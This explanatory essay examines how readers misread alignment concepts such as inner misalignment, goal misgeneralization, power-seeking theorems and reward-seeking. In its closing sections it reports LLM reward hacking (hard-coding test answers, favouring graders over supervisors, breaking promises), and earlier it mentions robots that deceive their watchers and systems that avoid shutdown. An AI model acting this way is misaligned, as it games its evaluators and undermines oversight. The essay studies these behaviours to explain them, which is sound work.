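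The two groups read the same words, so the fluency of the text can't explain the difference. Perhaps asking a question and getting an instant reply made students feel that they had already done some of the work, or they read the answers less carefully. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also needs repeating, because its 102 students were split among three groups. And because the answers were fixed in advance, it provides little evidence about long conversations in which a user asks the chatbot to correct her own explanation.

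Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with web search in much larger experiments, published in 2025. Participants learned about an everyday topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for somebody else. Those who learned from a chatbot's summary wrote shorter and less original advice than those who followed search results, even when the core facts were the same. But they also reported shallower knowledge, so they seem to have noticed at least part of the problem.

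These results are compatible. A person may realise that she learned less from a summary than she would have from an hour of searching, and still overestimate how well she could explain the subject. The results also suggest that fluent answers don't always leave people feeling well informed.

PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study of people who used a chatbot to answer questions. Participants were highly confident whether or not their answers were right, and most copied the questions into the chatbot and accepted its answers without much checking. The study measured how well people judge answers produced with a chatbot's help, which is different from how well they judge what they could do without it. The second kind of judgment matters more to someone trying to understand alignment, and the first to someone who only wants a correct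 answer.

### The case for clear writing

Plain writing can still help readers understand more than obscure writing does. In *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, Bredbenner and Simon (2019) randomly assigned 538 people to different kinds of summary of research papers from *Nature*. Videos and plain-language summaries produced better comprehension than the published abstracts, and people also felt that they understood more. In *Straight from the scientist's mouth*, Kerwer, Chasiotis and colleagues (2022) found that plain-language summaries helped lay readers understand psychology research and learn from it.

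These findings are compatible with the easiness effect, because understanding and overconfidence can rise together. Suppose that after reading a difficult article, someone can answer three questions out of ten and expects to answer three. After a clear article, she can answer six but expects to answer eight. She understands twice as much but judges her understanding less accurately. That trade-off is probably fine if she wants to follow the news, but less so if she is about to advise a minister.

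Psychologists have also tried making texts harder to read, hoping that readers would slow down and think. In 2011, Connor Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that students remembered more from material in hard-to-read fonts. But when Xie, Zhou and Liu pooled the experiments on such texts in 2018, they found no overall benefit for recall or transfer, although readers of the harder versions thought they had learned less.

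There are also doubts about how much experimental manipulations of fluency matter outside the laboratory. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016), an article for teachers from Improve with Metacognition, calls the claim that such manipulations would also harm ordinary study "unfounded and unlikely". It recommends research on more realistic differences, such as those between instructors. Carpenter's finding about study time fits these doubts.

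### What a writer can do

A writer should therefore keep the sentences easy and say explicitly what is hard about the subject. *How to Put It Plainly?* (Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized studies which found that it was important to explain or replace technical terms, and that too much statistical detail made summaries worse to read. So a writer explaining inner misalignment should say directly that researchers disagree about the definition, rather than keep the jargon just to remind readers that they aren't experts.

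In earlier experiments reviewed by Salzmann and colleagues, Scharrer's group told readers that a claim was controversial or that a topic was complex, and each statement partly reduced the easiness effect. Labels warning that fact-checkers disputed a text made readers want an expert more, though easy texts kept their advantage. But when Salzmann and colleagues showed people a four-and-a-half-minute video about the easiness effect, it made no difference to how they rated the studies they watched next. This suggests that writers do better to say what is uncertain about a particular claim than to warn readers about the easiness effect, although nobody has compared the two directly.

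A question can also help if the reader sees the answer. After the white-cat story, a writer could ask which new photographs would have exposed the problem. The answer is photographs of black cats or white sheep, since adding more white cats would not have exposed it. A reader who had answered "more cats" would then know what she had missed.

Writers can also use such questions to test a draft. Asking people whether an article was clear mostly measures how it felt to read. If readers all say it was clear but can't work out which photographs the programmer needed, the writer should revise the explanation rather than the prose style.

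## Inner misalignment, a term with several definitions

In its simplest form, inner misalignment means that a system trained on one goal ends up pursuing another. Researchers disagree about when this description applies. Some apply it only to systems that search internally for ways to achieve an objective of their own, while others look only at how a system behaves in new situations. Experimenters have shown the behaviour in several simple video games. Evidence of internal search is more recent, and the clearest comes from small networks that solve puzzles. A reader who doesn't know there are two definitions can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

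### How popular explainers present it

Rafael Harth's *Inner Alignment* explains the idea using two terms. The base objective is the standard by which the training process scores models. If training produces a mesa-optimizer, the mesa-objective is whatever that model searches for ways to achieve. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the two to match. Harth warns that its red-door maze example is "thoroughly contrived" and would not occur in practice. He uses it to explain the problem and leaves open how likely the problem is.

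A reader then commented on *Inner Alignment* with a shorter version for people with short attention spans. It defines outer alignment as finding a reward function that matches our values, and inner alignment as making sure the AI really optimizes that function. This version is easy to remember, but it leaves out the search. Someone who had learned only this version would count the white-cat program as inner misalignment, although Harth explicitly does not. The short version also encourages the separate mistake of thinking that trained systems seek reward.

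Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* uses the example of a strawberry-picking robot. Its programmers reward it whenever strawberries land in a metal bucket, but they train it only on sunny days, and it learns to aim for whatever gleams. In the evening it throws the strawberries at a streetlight. Alexander then supposes that the programmers test the robot at night. A robot that is a collection of reflexes makes the same mistake, and they correct it. A clever mesa-optimizer might put the strawberries in the bucket for as long as people are watching. Both robots have the same wrong goal, but only the one that plans is hard to catch. A reader who remembers only the streetlight has lost the part of the story about mesa-optimizers.

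Alexander also told his readers that, as far as anyone knew in April 2022, no full mesa-optimizers existed. He counted the Go program AlphaGo as only a partial case because DeepMind had written its objective in by hand. *Mesa-Optimization* also uses "inner alignment problems" to mean problems with a mesa-optimizer, and it recommends Rob Miles's video on the topic.

### The search definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the main source for both Harth and Alexander. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition doesn't depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed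 it did the searching.

Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches possible weights for ones that score well. If the model it produces also searches, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the model the mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

That leaves three goals that can differ: what the programmers intend, what the training process scores, and what the mesa-optimizer searches for. Outer misalignment is a gap between the first and second, and inner misalignment is a gap between the second and third.

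On this definition, nobody can diagnose inner misalignment just by watching a system. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can attribute an objective to anything based on its behaviour, even a bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. In their version of the red-door maze, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. Later the doors are blue and some other objects are red. An agent that now heads for the red objects has clearly learned the wrong thing, but it is a misaligned mesa-optimizer only if it chooses its route by searching, which they assume it does.

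Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, but wrote in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In another footnote, they wrote that they did not expect their analogy with evolution to "live up to intense scrutiny". Harth passes on one reason for caution about the analogy: evolution tries random mutations and keeps what works, whereas the usual training algorithm calculates which change to the weights would reduce the error. Alexander writes that training is "a little bit like evolution" but does not discuss this difference.

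### The behaviour definition

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, uses the term more broadly. In his view, inner alignment has failed if circumstances change and the system behaves, with catastrophic results, as though it were optimizing an objective other than the one people wanted. His definition applies however the system chooses its actions, which is appealing because a system that followed a huge collection of rules of thumb might do as much damage as one that chose its actions by search.

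Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted Shah's name for a competent failure of this kind, goal misgeneralization, and gave the first experimental demonstrations. They also gave it a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system takes in a new environment. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over a list of possible goals. Let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability if the system merely reacts to whatever is in front of it, averaged over possible sets of reactions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward and, on average,

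$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The researchers tested this definition on a small grid. A program that kept going to the goal's old location was classed as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For a program that had memorised one route, and wandered at random when it started somewhere else, the probability was 0.07. So the definition separates a competent mistake from incompetence. But it uses only the path, so it can't distinguish a network that reached the old location by search from one that got there by some other means. The calculation also becomes unmanageable in large environments, so for their video games the researchers compared how often the agent ended up in different places.

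### CoinRun, from training to testing

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco's group trained an agent on 100,000 levels, giving it 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score and the reward didn't favor either behavior. Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ran on to the end of the level whether or not it had passed the coin.

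In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different scoring method and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, up-right and down-right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come simply from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

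A reader who is told that the agent "ignored the coin" would probably predict that it hardly ever got one. To make a better prediction, the reader would have to think about what a character running to the right is likely to bump into. "Ignored" may also be slightly too strong, because Langosco and colleagues' trained agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent would if it couldn't see the coin.

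The failure was surprisingly easy to reduce. When Langosco's group placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of them, the agent did much better in testing. One researcher commenting on an early version of the work read the graph as showing that failures fell to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere.

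The remedy works because the new levels don't reward an agent for running past the coin. Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information differently. Their method used levels with moved coins, but no rewards from those levels, to produce two candidate goals. After one choice between them and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Both remedies require someone to find out which features coincided in the training data, and adding variety isn't always so effective. Langosco's group also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

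CoinRun is also a good way to practise deriving a prediction. The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. It would behave the same way under either goal until someone made the wall passable. Langosco's group did this, and the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "go right" is the better description.

### What CoinRun leaves open

Under the behaviour definition, the CoinRun agent is a clear case of inner misalignment. Under the search definition, these results don't show whether it is one. The network might compare possible routes and pick the one that leads furthest to the right, or it might equally have learned to press "right", with a set of reactions for monsters and gaps. Either network would run past the coin and through the wall. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

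Even if the network does store an objective, it isn't obvious whether to look for it in the actor, which chooses the agent's moves, or the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, but the actor carried on past it. In a comparison of 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent may also have failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. In that case the error was partly one of perception, and "it learned the wrong goal" is a rather loose description.

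### Looking for search inside networks

Researchers have to examine the network itself to apply the search definition. The best results so far come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network built without a model of how the game works. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, which way it would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the network abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked.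 The researchers could make the network form and carry out a different plan by altering this activity.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, record the direction in which a box on each square will move. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Clearing the contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

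Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. The objective of the Sokoban-playing network they studied differs from its training reward, though the difference is harmless in that game. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points during training, but the network's plans contain no information about their length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one tends to connect first, and the researchers found a way to make it take the longer one.

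Their conclusion seems right if one reads "explicitly represented" fairly generously. The network does search, guided by the targets. But its preference for short routes comes from how quickly routes join up, and is not listed anywhere in the network as an objective. Someone who insisted on a separate, readable objective could call this a borderline case.

These are also small networks that play one game. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines this question with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to navigate a grid. The study decodes a map of where the model believed things were from its internal activity. An agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about the grid,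 so the study evaluates the model's moves against this map and also looks for plans in its activity.

The same approach might show whether the CoinRun agent fails to detect a moved coin or detects it and runs past it. But finding a map or even a plan in a model would not show that the model has a different goal from the one its developers trained it on.

### Five cases to sort

A reader who has understood both definitions should be able to apply them. Here are five cases, the last of them invented:

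1. The CoinRun agent runs past a coin that the researchers have moved.
2. An agent plays a boat-racing game in which its programmers reward it for points. It goes round in circles collecting points and never finishes the race.
3. Human beings, who are products of evolution, use contraception.
4. The Sokoban network searches for routes but does not keep count of steps, although its training reward did.
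5. A warehouse robot that has only ever practised on dry floors skids on a wet one and falls over.

| Case | Inner misalignment on the search definition? | On the behaviour definition? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Unknown | Yes |
| Boat racer | No sign of it | No |
| Contraception | Yes, if evolution counts as training | Yes, if evolution counts as training |
| Sokoban network | Arguably, but it is harmless | No |
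| Warehouse robot | No sign of it | No |

The boat racer and the CoinRun agent look alike because each does something silly in a video game. Langosco and colleagues offer a useful way to tell them apart by their scores. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward its programmers chose, while the boat racer scores very well on its own. The boat racer's programmers rewarded points but wanted it to finish the race, and this gap between intention and reward makes its behavior a case of outer misalignment.

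People plan, mostly for things like food, sex and company, whereas evolution selects for leaving copies of their genes. Contraception was new, people used it competently, and many now have fewer children than they could, so the case fits either definition to the extent that evolution is analogous to training. It isn't the cleanest example, since a couple might use contraception to space out births and raise healthier children. Harth and Alexander both mention a better one, sperm banks. Donating as often as possible would be an easy way for a man to spread his genes, yet sperm banks have to pay donors.

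John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, instead calls contraception a failure to generalize, because it didn't exist in the ancestral environment and evolution had no chance to select against it. He reserves the term inner misalignment for mismatches that were already present in training and that better optimization would have removed. His example is masturbation, which was always available. Richard Ngo objects that most plausible threats involve an AI gaining abilities it did not have in training, so a definition tied closely to training may be less useful.

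Researchers have found search in the Sokoban network, but there is no bad behaviour for it to explain, which is the reverse of CoinRun. Under the 2019 definition, any gap between the training reward and the network's own objective counts as inner misalignment. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) relaxed this, defining a mesa-optimizer as inner aligned if perfect pursuit of its objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the objective it was trained on. The Sokoban network would probably count as inner aligned under the 2020 definition.

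The robot is simply incompetent on wet floors. If it had crossed the wet floor quickly but delivered its load to the wrong shelf, the failure might have been goal misgeneralization.

The search definition excludes the white-cat program. It is harder to say whether the behaviour definition includes it, because one would have to decide whether the program competently looks for white animals or is just bad at recognising cats. Langosco and colleagues note that goals and capabilities are difficult to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples, as this one does.

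### What newcomers report

One participant in Refine, a programme for alignment researchers, described having been confused by these terms "for the longest time". When somebody mentioned a case of inner misalignment, the participant would wonder how anyone had established that a mesa-optimizer was present. The participant realised only much later that the two of them had been talking about different things. After many conversations and more reading, the participant felt that the matter was finally clear and stopped asking people what they meant by inner alignment. The participant then became confused again, this time over "robustness" and "alignment", which some researchers treat as separate concepts.

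This is a single recollection, but it comes close to the illusion of understanding, because the person felt they had understood the term until an unfamiliar use of it exposed a gap. It also suggests that such a gap can go unnoticed for a long time because two people can discuss "inner misalignment" without realizing they mean different things by it.

A different mistake came up in the discussion under *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*. A self-described non-expert suggested that outer alignment is getting the AI to know what we want, and inner alignment is getting it to care. This shorthand is clear and memorable, but it gets outer alignment wrong. Outer alignment is about whether people can write down the right reward, and inner alignment is about what the trained system ends up pursuing. The commenter learned of the mistake when someone replied that any sufficiently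 powerful AI will know what we want.

In the same discussion, another commenter said that inner misalignment is in practice "basically not a thing". Someone replied by citing a DeepMind article about undesired goals as an empirical example. That article is about goal misgeneralization, so it is a good answer under the behaviour definition but doesn't settle anything under the search definition.

### Are readers confused because researchers disagree?

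Perhaps readers are confused because researchers haven't agreed on what the words mean. Hubinger wrote his clarification because he had seen "a lot of confusion". He reserved "inner alignment" for the search definition and used "objective robustness" for the broader idea. A later reviewer who was more comfortable with mathematics still found the definitions confusing and asked for precise notation and at least a toy model. In 2022, a participant in an introductory alignment course wrote a final project on the disagreement, applying the definitions of Hubinger, Shah and Wentworth to a series of examples. The three definitions gave the same answer for only some of the examples.

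Researchers can also disagree about where outer alignment ends. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* begins with a system whose programmers reward it for answering questions correctly. It kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. Some would blame the reward for not penalising kidnapping. Others feel that the reward was fine for a question-answering system and that the training should have taught it not to kidnap anyone. The paper proposes deciding in advance what the reward function is responsible for. Checking the score, as with the boat racer, would put the blame on the reward, but some people would still feel that a programmer shouldn't have to mention kidnapping.

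The disagreement over definitions explains why a reader might hesitate over CoinRun, and a reader who hesitates there may understand more than one who answers at once. But it can't explain every mistake. None of these definitions makes the boat racer a case of inner misalignment or makes outer alignment a matter of what an AI knows. Harth's commenter also dropped the search condition even though Harth had stated it explicitly.

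Disagreement among researchers also doesn't explain why a reader would feel sure. Knowing about it should make readers less confident, but an explainer has to tell them. Harth wrote that he introduced his terms to make sure his definition was the same one people would read elsewhere, but it matches only Hubinger's definition and not Shah's. A reader who finds a single definition in a clear article, with an assurance like this, has little reason to suspect that another exists. The dispute and the illusion are therefore not really rival explanations, because the dispute probably contributes to the illusion.

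### The split between inner and outer

Even someone who sorted all five cases correctly could assume that alignment consists of an inner problem and an outer problem. This assumption appears in a list of common traps by writers who had noticed new alignment researchers falling into them. Newcomers hear that there is inner and outer alignment, or that inner alignment is the most important problem, and set to work without realising that the split is only one possible model. The list also warns newcomers against assuming that they must be stupid whenever they can't follow something, since the explanation may be bad or the claim wrong. Both warnings are based on the writers' impressions, and the list gives no figures for how common either trap is.

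Some researchers reject the split between inner and outer alignment. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Alex Turner describes the strategy behind the split in three steps. Developers capture what they want in a loss function, a formula for scoring the system. They train the AI with that function, then get the AI to care exclusively about optimizing that objective. Turner argues that each step introduces a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. A teacher can use marks to help a child learn without wanting the child to care only about marks. A reader who has learned that inner and outer alignment are the two halves of the problem might struggle to follow this objection, because Turner denies that the problem has to be divided that way.

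## Instrumental convergence, the slogan and the theorems

Popular explanations often reduce instrumental convergence to the slogan that whatever an AI wants, it will want to survive, because it can't get what it wants once someone has switched it off. This slogan is more familiar than the term "instrumental convergence", which most of the AI experts in Field's survey had not heard of. Researchers have proved similar theorems about how many possible goals favour staying on, but these don't give the probability that a particular trained system will have such a goal. A reader who knows the theorems exist, but not what they assume, can easily mistake an informal argument for a proof.

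### The informal argument

Steve Omohundro made the argument for instrumental convergence in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the argument separates an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from the instrumental goals that help it achieve them. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Survival is the obvious candidate. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead. Other candidates are acquiring resources, gaining information and keeping one's final goals unchanged, since an agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if someone makes it want something else.

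The one-line version drops Bostrom's qualification that the claim holds for a wide range of goals, not all of them. A machine whose main goal was to be switched off would be an exception. "Want to survive" also suggests an instinct. In 2019, "Don't Fear the Terminator" argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. That is a fair reply to the slogan but not to Bostrom, since the coffee robot stays on in order to get the coffee. Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, thought the article raised one good question, which was why people, who choose an AI's objective, must choose one that favours power.

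### A choice with four outcomes

A small example shows the kind of answer mathematics can give. Suppose a system can either shut down or continue and then choose to make tea, coffee or cocoa. Each of these four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so the chance of a tie is zero. The system always picks the outcome with the highest reward.

Nothing distinguishes the four outcomes in advance, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal for a quarter of reward functions, and continuing is optimal for the rest. With $n$ outcomes after continuing, continuing is optimal for $n/(n+1)$ of reward functions, or 99% if there are 99 drinks.

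Swapping rewards gives the same answer. If shutdown is worth 10, tea 6, coffee 3 and cocoa 1, shutting down is optimal, but swapping shutdown's reward with that of any drink makes continuing optimal. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the outcomes, 6 give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to a drink. Any four different numbers would give the same split, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

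### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this swapping argument. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy beats it. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, among all the ways of rearranging any reward function's numbers, at least as many favour the claim as oppose it.

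Their main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, so only the states they end up in matter. Roughly, if one set of possible endings contains a copy of another, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. Shutdown counts as a single ending because an agent can't leave it. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions whenever there are enough other endings. In Pac-Man, a player who turns left into a ghost dies, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away from the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

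Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state $s$. It is the reward that an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average per step.

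If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 10, shutdown has a power of 5, the average of one draw, and the state after continuing has a power of 7.5, the average of the best of three. Doubling every reward would double both figures, but the share of reward functions that favour continuing would still be three quarters. A state's power is therefore different from the share of reward functions that favour going there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

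Power in this sense is an ability to get whatever the agent values, which need not involve control over people. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, or when, policies that seek power tend to disempower others. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some reward functions more likely than others.

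### When training favours shutdown

The likelihood of each arrangement matters a great deal, because "three quarters of reward functions" gives every arrangement an equal vote. Suppose training makes each of the 6 arrangements with shutdown on top $w$ times as likely as each of the other 18. Then

$$P(\text{the system continues})=\frac{18}{18+6w}=\frac{3}{3+w}.$$

The system continues three quarters of the time if $w$ is 1, as in the original case, but only 5% of the time if $w$ is 57. Eighteen of the 24 arrangements still favour continuing, but we can no longer use that count to predict what the system will do.

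Training can also make shutdown less likely. Developers who reward a system only for finishing long tasks might lower $w$ to a third, and the system would then continue 90% of the time. So the example gives no reason to expect a trained system to accept shutdown.

With $n$ drinks instead of three, the probability that the system continues is $n/(n+w)$. If $w$ stayed at 57 while $n$ rose to a million, the system would almost certainly continue. But if training put shutdown on top 95% of the time however many drinks were available, adding more wouldn't change the probability. Much of the disagreement about these theorems is about which case is closer to real training, and we can't settle that by counting reward functions.

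### Decision-makers that don't optimise

Real systems are not perfect optimisers, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the swapping argument doesn't need them to be. It needs a decision procedure that is what they call retargetable, meaning that someone can redirect it by changing a setting, such as its reward function. Elsewhere, Turner gives the example of a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which is not retargetable because no tiny nudge will make it roll to a different place.

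Suppose each setting that makes a procedure choose shutdown can be rearranged in $n$ ways that make the procedure continue, and no two shutdown settings share a rearrangement. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favour continuing as favour shutdown. In the drinks example, $n$ is 3.

The theorem covers a surprising range of procedures. A program that ignores its rewards and picks one of the four outcomes at random will continue three quarters of the time, so it "tends to seek power" in the technical sense even though it doesn't want anything. A program that always shuts down, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A reader who knows only the slogan would probably think the random program doesn't tend to seek power.

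Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are hard to find. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward could teach it to prefer the rooms beyond. An algorithm that explores well can be redirected by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power over the world. The first claim is plausible, since a useful method should work for many tasks. But neither claim is a theorem, and their theorem doesn't cover which settings developers will choose.

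Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added training to the analysis. They consider all the goals that fit the rewards a system received in training, and ask what it would do when it later faces a choice about shutdown. If the drinks system had only encountered tea, any values for shutdown, coffee and cocoa would fit its training equally well, and the swapping argument would apply to those three.

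The result relies on the simplifying assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit the rewards. That is doubtful, because training can favour one goal over another that fits equally well, as happened in CoinRun.

### A reader and an author disagree

In 2023, the question-and-answer site AISafety.info published an explainer called *What are the power-seeking theorems?*, which markov (2023) listed among the site's new articles in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An undated copy of the explainer defines power correctly and warns that the theorems "do not prove our certain doom". But it also says the theorems predict that power-seeking will become more probable as agents become more advanced, which Turner and Tadepalli offered as speculation.

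In a comment on the announcement, a reader signing as CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that the explainer had defined power wrongly. The reader had gone through two of the three papers a few months earlier, was 85% confident, and thought that power was more about the number of states an agent can reach. Jannes Elstner, who wrote the explainer, correctly replied that power is average optimal value and quoted the 2022 paper to show it.

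The reader's other objection was better. The theorems concern a collection of agents with different reward functions, so they don't show that any particular agent will seek power. To illustrate this, the reader invented a game that lasts up to a million steps. The agent can quit at any step, and each possible reward function rewards quitting at exactly one step. At step 436, the agent does better to play on under more than 99.9% of the reward functions. But a developer who wants the agent to quit at that step can reward it for doing so.

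Elstner accepted this point about Turner's work but replied that Krakovna and Kramar don't choose reward functions at random. The reader admitted to misremembering their paper, concluded that they and Elstner mostly agreed apart from terminology, and offered to add a short caveat to the explainer.

The exchange shows how a test of understanding can mislead. The reader would have failed a quiz on the definition of power, yet saw the most important limit of the theorems and invented a new case to demonstrate it. Anyone who had memorised the explainer would have passed, although the undated copy covers that limit only with a remark about "many simplifying assumptions". The reader also gave a single confidence rating of 85% to a comment that was half right, which doesn't show which half needed checking.

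### Turner's reassessment

Turner came to think that his first paper was misleading. On his website, he calls optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and says the paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system is trying to get. He still found the mathematics beautiful, and he thought the sequel had a chance of applying to realistic systems.

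Turner was harsher in a retreat memo that is mainly an attack on counting arguments about AI scheming. He wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. In a footnote, he gives both of his papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

The proofs are still valid, but Turner changed his mind about whether they describe the systems people actually train. Ylikoski's warning about confusing a theory with the phenomenon applies here, because hardly anyone could have understood the theorems better than Turner. He had earlier written that he had become "a lot less confused about instrumental convergence" and that his formal definitions were great abstractions for it. A later note on the same page warns that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception.

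He also did not conclude that AI is safe. The memo lists risks that still worry him, including governments misusing AI and people turning AI systems into agents and instructing them to carry out huge projects.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

When an AI is trained with rewards, the reward is a score that only determines how the network's weights change. The network isn't given anything. Training makes whatever the network was doing when it scored well more likely, and that behavior may have nothing to do with the score itself. Readers may easily make the mistake of assuming that the AI wants rewards, because the usual comparison is to a dog that sits for a biscuit, and the dog presumably wants the biscuit.

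The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. If training with a reward function doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues it, a result about what is optimal for most reward functions doesn't carry over to most trained systems.

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner also predicted that systems trained by reinforcement learning would not mainly pursue their reward signal. Since then, language models have often cheated on tasks, which is widely known as reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead write down the answers the tests check for. Turner calls this specification gaming and argues that it doesn't refute him, because such a model has found an unintended way to do the task and may not be pursuing the score. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function,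 which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result supports Turner, but rewriting the reward function is only one way of pursuing reward, and he acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test the others. He had also argued that a system is unlikely to make reward its main goal because it doesn't know early in training that reward exists. He withdrew that argument because a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably tampers with its reward, or deceives whoever assigns it, instead of doing its task.

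Other evidence is less favourable to him. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that reason about how people will evaluate them and deliberately take unwanted actions to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) then found a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that graders reward one coding style while, for example, OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it was told graders reward, the model is following the graders' preference over the leadership's.

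The differences between the copies tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the differences stayed fairly small. In another test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, and the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also give an example in which the user asks for a random odd number, stray text indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

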